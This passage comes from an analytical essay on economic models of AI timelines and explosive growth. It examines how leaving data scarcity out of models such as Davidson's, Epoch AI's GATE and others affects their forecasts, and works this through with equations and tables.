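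Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 methods. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would use 1.8 × 10¹⁸ tokens, about 6,000 times the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for public human text. This figure is only a rough illustration, because it applies a law for text far outside its range and some of the training Davidson has in mind would consist of long tasks. It still suggests how large a gap his model assumes data-saving methods and new sources of data will fill.

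So far, though, AI has progressed faster than Davidson's model predicted, so leaving out data has not been its main error. The model's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast by a group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. With updated inputs, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

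### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment pays for compute, compute enables automation, automation drives economic growth, and growth funds more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of total consumption over time.

An effective operation costs 1/(H × S), where H is the number of operations a dollar of hardware can perform each year and S is the efficiency of software. The size of the largest training run, C_T, grows by whatever compute the planner devotes to training:

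dC_T/dt = D(t)

(D(t) in GATE is an amount of compute and has nothing to do with data.) The training run then determines the fraction of tasks that AI can automate:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C/C₀) / Δ

Here C is training compute, adjusted for how long the finished model runs on each task. C₀ is the value of C at which automation starts to spread beyond its initial share f₀, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude from there to full automation. Over that range, every tenfold increase in C automates the same additional share of tasks, until all are automated.

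This last equation should include a data term. One way to add it is to replace C with the balanced equivalent used earlier for the growth paths, which is the compute that would give the same loss if text had grown in proportion to √C. The next table does this for a Δ of 4, the size of Davidson's gap. It assumes that developers start from the compute-optimal mix with exponents of 0.35, that text stops growing just as automation begins to spread, and that compute is unlimited.

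| Text after automation begins to spread | Highest balanced equivalent, as a multiple of C₀ | Share of the remaining tasks that AI can automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace with compute | no limit | 100% |
| Fixed, one pass | 52 | 43% |
| Fixed, repeated, with overfitting | about 120 | 52% |
| Fixed, repeated without harm | about 14,000 | 100% |

The row with overfitting uses Lovelace and colleagues' result for small models, in which training on a fixed text could at best match a compute-optimal run on 11 times as much text. The last row uses the 2023 law for repeated text without its discount for large models. Data-saving methods raise these limits quickly. A method that makes each token worth three raises the balanced equivalent ninefold, which would increase the share from 43% to 67% with one pass over a fixed text. The same equation can therefore give full automation or leave half of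 the remaining tasks undone, depending on an assumption it does not include.

GATE does include several other limits. Hardware and software efficiency both approach maximum values, and the heat that the Earth can shed puts a ceiling on total computation. Epoch AI also limits how far extra compute for running a model can make up for a smaller training run:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the factor by which developers increase the compute for each task. With an m of 2, using 100 times the compute per task is worth a training run 10 times as large. But ι has a maximum, beyond which only a larger training run helps. The elasticity between the two uses of compute is 1 up to that maximum and zero after it. The evidence on text also suggests easy replacement at first and a limit later, so a data term in GATE could take a similar form.

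Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out data could make its automation timelines too optimistic, especially for complex tasks that depend on physical experiments. It says that modelling data requirements and the availability of data over time would be a useful extension, which would help show whether a shortage noticeably slows automation. It also proposes treating data as a "complementary input alongside compute", which already suggests a σ below 1.

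The results of Epoch AI's model depend on a strong assumption, which Epoch AI stated when it announced the model, that any task can eventually be automated with enough compute and innovation. Under that assumption, economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI advises against reading such outputs as precise predictions. With the model's default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI. A shortage of data would make that investment less attractive, because each further unit of compute would automate fewer tasks.

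### Data as part of software progress

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* implicitly assumes, according to its authors, that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. It extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then adjusts the trend for changes in compute, research labour and AI's contribution to its own development.

Under this assumption, if automated AI research makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, the supply of useful data also grows ten times as fast. That is plausible for data that better methods can produce, such as programming problems that a computer can check, but much less plausible for laboratory measurements or records of how people do their jobs, which take time to collect however good the algorithms are. The assumption is therefore least plausible for the fastest takeoffs.

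Lifland made a rough adjustment by hand, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks. He doesn't say how much of the delay is due to each. He guesses that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Some growth economists have begun to treat data as a separate input. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, include it when they derive a condition for accelerating progress.

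### Fixed proportions, stated openly

Hao and Merrill include data in their model from the start, defining an AI model's quality as the smaller of a·N^α and b·D^β. A monopolist chooses N, D and how much of the AI model's output to sell.

Now suppose that only D tokens exist and that the firm would like more. Quality cannot rise above b·D^β, so the firm stops enlarging the model when a·N^α = b·D^β. The best model size is therefore

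N = (b/a)^(1/α) × D^(β/α)

If a dollar buys E operations, training costs

spending = 6ND/E = 6 × (b/a)^(1/α) × D^(1 + β/α) / E

When the exponents are equal, spending is proportional to D²/E. Twice as much text justifies four times the spending, because the firm also trains a model twice as large. Twice as many operations per dollar halves the spending, because the firm needs no more operations than before. More effective use of data (a higher b) raises spending, since the same text then supports a larger model. (The abstract of the paper has the sign of this last effect the wrong way round.)

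The formula does not include the price that customers will pay. If the firm was already using all the available text, it would train the same model on the same text even if demand for AI doubled.

These results apply only once text runs out. While text is plentiful, cheaper chips lead the firm to train larger models on more text, and spending can rise. In this model, training spending would therefore peak around the time text became the limit, then fall with the price of compute. Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's estimate that hardware efficiency improves by a factor of 1.37 a year, which would mean spending falls by 27% a year.

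### The same firm under the Chinchilla law

Hao and Merrill do not work out the capped case for the Chinchilla law, so the comparison that follows is a new calculation. Text is again fixed at D, so the data term B/D^β is out of the firm's control, but a larger model still lowers the size term A/N^α. Suppose that each unit of loss removed is worth v dollars to the firm. It then chooses N to minimise

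v × A/N^α + 6ND/E

A model that is 1% larger costs 1% more to train and removes α percent of the size term. At the best size the two effects are equal in dollars:

6ND/E = α × v × A/N^α

Solving for N shows that it is proportional to (v × E/D)^(1/(1+α)). Substituting this back gives

spending ∝ v^(1/(1+α)) × (D/E)^(α/(1+α))

The price of an operation is 1/E, and spending is proportional to that price raised to the power α/(1+α), which is 0.26 when α is 0.35. The number of operations the firm buys is its spending times E, so it rises as E^(1/(1+α)), or E^0.74.

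| Change, with everything else the same | Spending, fixed proportions | Compute bought, fixed proportions | Spending, Chinchilla law | Compute bought, Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute becomes half as expensive | −50% | unchanged | −16% | +67% |
| The supply of text doubles | +300% | +300% | +20% | +20% |
| Lower loss becomes twice as valuable | unchanged | unchanged | +67% | +67% |

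Spending falls under both laws when compute gets cheaper, but the quantity of compute matters more for forecasting AI progress, and it differs between the two. Under fixed proportions, a firm with no more text stops increasing its compute. Under the Chinchilla law, if hardware efficiency rises 1.37-fold a year, the same firm buys 26% more compute each year and its spending falls by only 8%.

The convenient assumption that each unit of loss has a constant value corresponds to a γ of 1 in Hao and Merrill's description of demand if the volume of sales is fixed. At the other end of their range, where γ is −1, the highest price rises in proportion to the inverse of reducible loss. Cheaper compute then leaves spending unchanged at the compute-optimal mix and reduces it once data are scarcer than that mix requires. The rate of decline approaches the same power of 0.26. So how customers value quality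 affects how much spending falls, but has little effect on whether it falls.

The effect of extra text is less certain. In the calculation above, doubling the text makes the best model 40% smaller, because each parameter takes twice as much compute to train and reduces loss no more than before. In the coupled formulas of Videau and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, extra text makes parameters more useful, which would weaken or reverse this effect.

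The choice of scaling law also affects what we can infer from current spending. Hao and Merrill conclude that if today's training runs are limited by data, spending on them is "unequivocally" growing faster than would maximise profit. That is true if compute and data must be used in fixed proportions, since only more text or better use of it could then justify an increase. Under the Chinchilla law, an increase could also be justified because a better model has become more valuable.

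Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold annual growth in operations, but their formulas are for spending in dollars. Dividing by the improvement in hardware gives growth in spending of about 3.6-fold a year. (The same correction changes their estimate of γ from −0.77 to about −0.62.) With text fixed, this growth in spending would maximise profit if the value of each unit of loss removed were growing about 6.4-fold a year. That is a lot, but a forecaster could compare it with the growth of AI revenue. The model with fixed proportions rules it out in advance.

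### When the simplifications are safe

Leaving out data does little damage over a few years of ordinary compute growth. In the earlier projection with repeated text, the loss stayed within 0.02 of the path with unlimited text for three years, while compute grew 64-fold. But the damage depends on how much compute grows, and a fast takeoff can involve much more growth in the same time. The median gap in Davidson's simulations is 3.3 orders of magnitude, or about 2,000-fold, and AI crosses it in about three years. Part of that is software progress, some of which may save data. Even so, a three-year takeoff strains the data supply far more than three ordinary years would, so a short horizon doesn't justify leaving data out.

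Another defence is that data have not yet been the constraint. Epoch AI argues that few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for better software. The record supports this, but it comes from years in which training sets grew almost as fast as compute. A good historical fit between compute and performance is therefore no evidence about what more compute would do without more data.

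The third defence of leaving data out is that models have to be manageable. GATE already has many uncertain inputs, and a data term would add at least an elasticity, a starting share and a forecast of supply. Nobody has measured any of these well for training sets of trillions of tokens. Omitting the term is reasonable in a study of something else, such as how investment responds to the prospect of automation. It is a problem when readers rely on the model's dates, because including the term could move them by years.

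Hao and Merrill defend fixed proportions on similar grounds, calling the assumption a "quite reasonable approximation" because parameters and tokens are complements under the Chinchilla law. That is fair for a firm with all the text it wants. Once text runs out, though, the return on enlarging the model without adding data determines how much compute the firm buys, and fixed proportions assume that return is zero.

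## When does a shortage of data prevent explosive growth?

A shortage of data prevents explosive growth if compute is a poor substitute for data (σ below 1) and the supply of data does not keep up with the economy. If data accumulate in step with output, σ can affect when growth explodes but not whether it does. "Explosive" here means that output becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy could reach that point, so such a result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

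### Output that pays for more compute

The projected growth paths above took the growth of compute as given. Explosive growth needs a feedback loop, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more compute. A small model of this loop has two equations:

Y = Q(C, U)^φ

dC/dt = b × Y

Q is a CES function of compute and unique data, and b is the compute the economy adds each year per unit of output. The exponent φ measures returns to scale, so doubling both compute and data multiplies output by 2^φ. Chips last forever in this model. If they wore out, the economy would also have to start with enough investment to replace them.

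Suppose that output is proportional to C^n. The growth rate of compute is then proportional to C^(n − 1). If n is below 1, growth slows as compute accumulates, and if n is exactly 1, growth is steady. If n is above 1, growth speeds up, and compute becomes infinite after

1 / ((n − 1) × g) years

where g is its initial growth rate. For example, an n of 1.3 and an initial growth rate of 30% a year give 11 years.

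In the small model, n equals φ × s, where s is the percentage by which Q rises when compute rises by 1%. If the amount of data is fixed, the ratio of compute to data keeps rising, and σ determines where s ends up:

- If σ is below 1, s falls toward zero. Output has a ceiling, so growth cannot explode.
- If σ is exactly 1, s stays equal to compute's weight, a. Growth explodes if φ × a is above 1.
- If σ is above 1, s rises toward 1. Growth explodes if φ is above 1.

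These conditions stay the same if data grow at a steady rate that does not depend on output. With σ below 1, output cannot exceed a fixed multiple of U^φ, so in the long run it grows at most φ times as fast as data.

The next table gives the outcomes for φ = 1.3 and equal weights. Compute and data both start at 1, and compute initially grows at 30% a year. In the last column, data also initially grow at 30% a year.

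| σ | Data fixed | Data grow by 3% a year | Data accumulate in step with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Output never exceeds 2.5 times its starting level | Growth settles at 3.9% a year | Infinite output after 11 years |
| 1 | Growth slows toward zero, but output has no ceiling | Growth settles at 5.6% a year | Infinite output after 11 years |
| 2 | Infinite output after 36 years | Infinite output after 34 years | Infinite output after 11 years |
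| ∞ | Infinite output after 22 years | Infinite output after 22 years | Infinite output after 11 years |

With fixed data and a σ of 2, growth slows before it accelerates. At the start, φ × s is only 0.65, so the growth rate of compute falls from 30% to 20% a year over the first 11 years. By then, compute's share is large enough for growth to accelerate. A forecaster who saw only the first decade might wrongly rule out explosive growth.

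### When output also brings in data

Now suppose that data accumulate in the same way as compute:

dU/dt = c × Y

where c is the amount of new data per unit of output. The ratio of compute to data then settles at b/c, after which both inputs grow at the same rate. Growth explodes if φ is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

σ drops out because of Euler's theorem, a standard result about returns to scale. If a production function has returns to scale of φ, the percentage responses of output to a 1% rise in each input add up to φ. Here a 1% rise in compute raises output by φ × s percent, and a 1% rise in data raises it by φ × (1 − s) percent. The elasticity σ determines how φ divides between compute and data as their ratio changes, but it doesn't affect the total. So when both inputs grow by 1%, output grows by φ percent, even if compute and data can only be used in fixed proportions.

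The elasticity still matters for timing if data are scarce at the start. Suppose σ is well below 1, data already limit output, and the stock of data is growing by 3% a year. With a φ of 1.3, output would take at least 1 / (0.3 × 0.03), or about 110 years, to become infinite. The economy meets the condition for explosive growth, but this would make no noticeable difference to a forecast for the next few decades.

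Data also probably would not keep pace with an accelerating economy. World output and the stock of web text have both been growing at roughly 3% a year, which fits the assumption. But people write most of that text, and the world would not have ten times as many writers if AI made the economy grow ten times as fast. Data that machines generate as they work, such as driving data from autonomous cars, is more likely to keep pace.

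Between fixed data and data that keep in step there is a range of possibilities. Suppose a 1% rise in output raises the amount of new data each year by e percent, where e is between 0 and 1. The condition for explosive growth becomes

- φ × e above 1, if σ is below 1
- φ × (a + e × (1 − a)) above 1, if σ is 1
- φ above 1, if σ is above 1

With a φ of 1.3 and equal weights, explosive growth requires e to exceed 0.77 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. In the third, the value of e makes no difference. So σ matters whenever data respond less than fully to output.

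Explosive growth requires less data under the Chinchilla law than under the CES function, because the optimal amount of text grows only as the square root of compute. If output is proportional to C^n when text is plentiful, growth explodes when n is above 1 and e is above 1/(2n). With n = 1.3, e only has to exceed 0.38, which is half the CES threshold for σ below 1.

However, under the law with exponents of 0.35, halving the reducible loss takes about 52 times the compute, even with plenty of text. If better training is the only benefit of compute, n exceeds 1 and growth explodes only if halving the loss raises output more than 52-fold. Explosive growth is easier to reach if extra compute also runs more copies of the model, or if AI improves technology.

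### A condition that includes AI research

Economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluator METR also model research. They derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. This outcome is weaker than infinite output because the acceleration may later stop.

Their condition draws on a general theory of feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In that theory, growth explodes if the combined feedback from technology and the economy is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to infinite output within six years.

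Cunningham and colleagues' condition is that the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

- In the research loop, more capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable.
- In the training loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data.
- In the research-compute loop, the extra output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

The training loop is the one that depends on data. Its strength is

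(response of output to capability) × (response of capability to training compute + response of capability to data)

where each response is the percentage change caused by a 1% change. In the small model, Q plays the part of capability. Its responses to compute and data are s and 1 − s, which add up to 1, and output responds to it by φ percent. The strength of the loop is therefore φ, which gives the same condition as before. If the training loop is stronger than 1 on its own, progress can accelerate without any improvement in algorithms.

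Adding the two responses is correct only if compute and data both accumulate one-for-one with output, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If data did not respond to output, the second response would disappear and the strength of the loop would be φ × s, which falls toward zero when σ is below 1. The formula applies to a single moment, so it does not contain the elasticity σ, which determines how the two responses change later.

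Output can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. A growing company can buy more data without raising the price much, as long as sellers have more to offer, so the one-for-one assumption is easier to defend for one company than for the world. There is little evidence on how strongly the whole economy's output responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

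### A gain of 9% against a threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the research loop, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They quantify it by multiplying three factors.

The first is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this factor at 1. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms. They assume that better algorithms act like more compute, and measure capability with Epoch AI's index. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The third factor is the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index. The loop sustains an acceleration if

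1 × 6.5 × (gain per point) > 1

so each point must make research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per index point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, just over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, and that newer systems are probably approaching it.

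### Does compute do as much on its own?

The slope of 6.5 points comes from models whose training data grew along with their compute, so it may overstate how much compute, or algorithms that act like compute, would help if data stopped growing.

We can use the Chinchilla law to estimate the size of this error. Suppose both exponents are 0.35, developers start from the compute-optimal mix and use each token once, and the index depends only on the reducible loss. For a very small increase in compute, the historical slope is right, because extra text has no marginal value at the compute-optimal mix. For larger increases, the slope falls as the data term comes to dominate the loss.

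| Growth in effective compute, data fixed | Index points per 2.7-fold increase in compute | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 15% |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 25% |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 46% |
| 1,000 times | 1.1 | 94% |

At the current pace, better algorithms alone would increase effective compute tenfold in about two years. With training compute also growing fivefold a year, the same increase would take about ten months. During an acceleration, the shortage would arrive sooner. Training on the same text repeatedly would postpone much of the decline, and data-saving algorithms could prevent it. The table therefore describes a pessimistic case, but it shows that the threshold depends on the supply of data, even though the calibration has no data term.

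Cunningham and colleagues guess that the response is nearly constant, because the index has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude. But training sets grew throughout that period, so the trend can't establish whether the response would stay constant without more data. If the response declines, the research loop must also outpace that decline for capability to accelerate, and the real thresholds in the lower rows would be higher than the table gives.

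They also describe a case where a shortage of data stops only part of the acceleration. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, a task with clear measures of success, while its other abilities lag because the data for them are missing. AI research would then accelerate without a matching rise in economic growth. Chan and colleagues cite estimates which imply that, once AI research is fully automatic, its pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half if no other bottleneck, such as a shortage of data, emerges.

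### Data as a by-product of work

In the model of Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, doing a task generates the data that machines need to do it better. Either people or machines can do each task. When machines do it, output is

y = f × U^η × K

where K is the capital assigned to the task, such as robots and computers, and f is a constant for that task. U is the task's data, which equals the initial stock plus everything the task has produced so far. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so each further doubling of the data adds the same percentage to the productivity of a machine.

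This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so Farboodi and colleagues assume, rather than estimate, an elasticity of 1 between capital (including compute) and data. The σ in their paper describes substitution between tasks and helps determine how much of the economy machines take over. When data from one task are no use for others, machines eventually do every task if σ is at most 1/η.

If capital is fixed, automation is slow. In the long run, the share of tasks that people do falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With an η of ½, the share halves each time t doubles. But if the economy invests part of its output in new capital, output becomes infinite in finite time. Farboodi and colleagues prove this for an economy in which all tasks are alike, and it holds however steeply the returns to data diminish and however poorly one task substitutes for another.

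The small model leads to the same result. Doubling both capital and data multiplies a task's output by 2^(1 + η), so returns to scale are increasing. Data also accumulate in step with output. By Euler's theorem, the explosion depends on the increasing returns and on the assumption that work supplies the data, not on the elasticity of 1 between capital and data.

A small η can delay the explosion for a long time. If capital and data both start out growing at 5% a year and capital does not wear out, output becomes infinite after 1 / (η × 0.05) years. That is 40 years for an η of 0.5 and 200 years for an η of 0.1.

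If the data were fixed, output in this model would be proportional to capital, so growth would continue at a steady rate. In the small model with σ below 1, fixed data end growth. The models differ because K here mostly stands for machines at work. A shortage of data limits how good each machine is, but the economy can still build more of them. In the small model, all the compute goes into improving performance, which has a ceiling. A shortage of training data could therefore rule out explosive growth but still allow fast growth, if nothing else is scarce.

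Two of the model's assumptions favour an explosion. The first is that a machine's productivity rises without limit as data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues base this on the Chinchilla formula for models so large that only the data term matters, and they treat productivity as the inverse of the remaining loss, which they call a "substantial" assumption. If productivity had a maximum, data would eventually stop adding to growth, and growth would settle at a steady rate.

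Second, data arrive automatically. This is already realistic for self-driving cars, which record more data the more they drive. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, companies have to pay lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data separately. Farboodi and colleagues expect more expert labelling and better recording of people's work to solve this problem.

### When delivering data is expensive

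Existing data may still be expensive to use. Someone has to obtain permission, put the records into a usable form and move them to the system that needs them. Suppose that each unit of AI service costs m for the model and its computing, and d for supplying the data:

cost per unit = m + d

Better models and cheaper chips can push m toward zero, but the total cost never falls below d. If supplying data is a fifth of the cost today, a dollar can never buy more than five times as much AI service as it does now. Growth that relies on ever cheaper AI eventually stops, even if the world has an unlimited stock of data. For growth to continue, innovation must reduce d as well.

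Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2026), in *Transportation, Innovation and Growth*, find a similar pattern for physical goods. In their model, growth eventually stops if manufacturers can improve their products but cannot affect the cost of shipping each unit, and it continues if firms also invest in better transport.

The contrast with *Data-Driven Automation* comes from how the cost of data changes as the economy grows. In that paper, each unit of output adds to the stock of data at no extra cost, whereas here each unit of AI service requires its own delivery of data. Computing cannot replace that data, so the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions. Rules that keep the data of different agencies or countries separate would raise d, while common formats would lower it.

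These assumptions suit different kinds of data. Developers can reuse a library of text for every later model, so it can support growth long after its owner has paid for it. A hospital's AI system, however, needs each new patient's records, which the hospital must collect and transfer, so its data costs rise with every use.

### Explosive growth in general

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the looser definition of explosive growth, growth above 30% a year. Their main argument that AI could cause it is that investment could increase the number of AI workers, but not the number of human workers. From the price of computing hardware, they roughly estimate that an AI that does the work of one person would cost $15,000 to build. At that cost, output would grow by more than 30% a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output, even without better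 technology. Research by AI could speed up growth further.

Regulation could restrict AI, automation could take many decades, and inputs such as land and energy might be hard to increase quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these objections to explosive growth serious but not decisive. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

Their growth model shows how much room there is for one scarce input. Output is proportional to technology times K^β, where K stands for everything that investment can increase. Growth accelerates if

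β + r > 1

where r is the long-run percentage rise in technology from a 1% rise in research. With their estimate of 0.32 for r, β has to exceed 0.68. Suppose data are the only input that investment cannot increase, σ is 1, and production has constant returns to scale. Growth can then explode as long as data's weight is below 32%. With σ below 1, data's weight would rise as data became scarcer, and would eventually pass that limit.

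Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach similar conclusions about any input in fixed supply. A gross complement eventually limits output, while in the Cobb–Douglas case long-run growth is

growth of technology ÷ share of the fixed input

Trammell and Korinek have land and other natural resources in mind, but the formula applies equally to data. If technology improved by 1.5% a year and data's share were 5%, output would grow by 30% a year, about ten times the world economy's recent rate. Growth would still never explode in the strict sense. With a share of 20%, output would grow by 7.5% a year.
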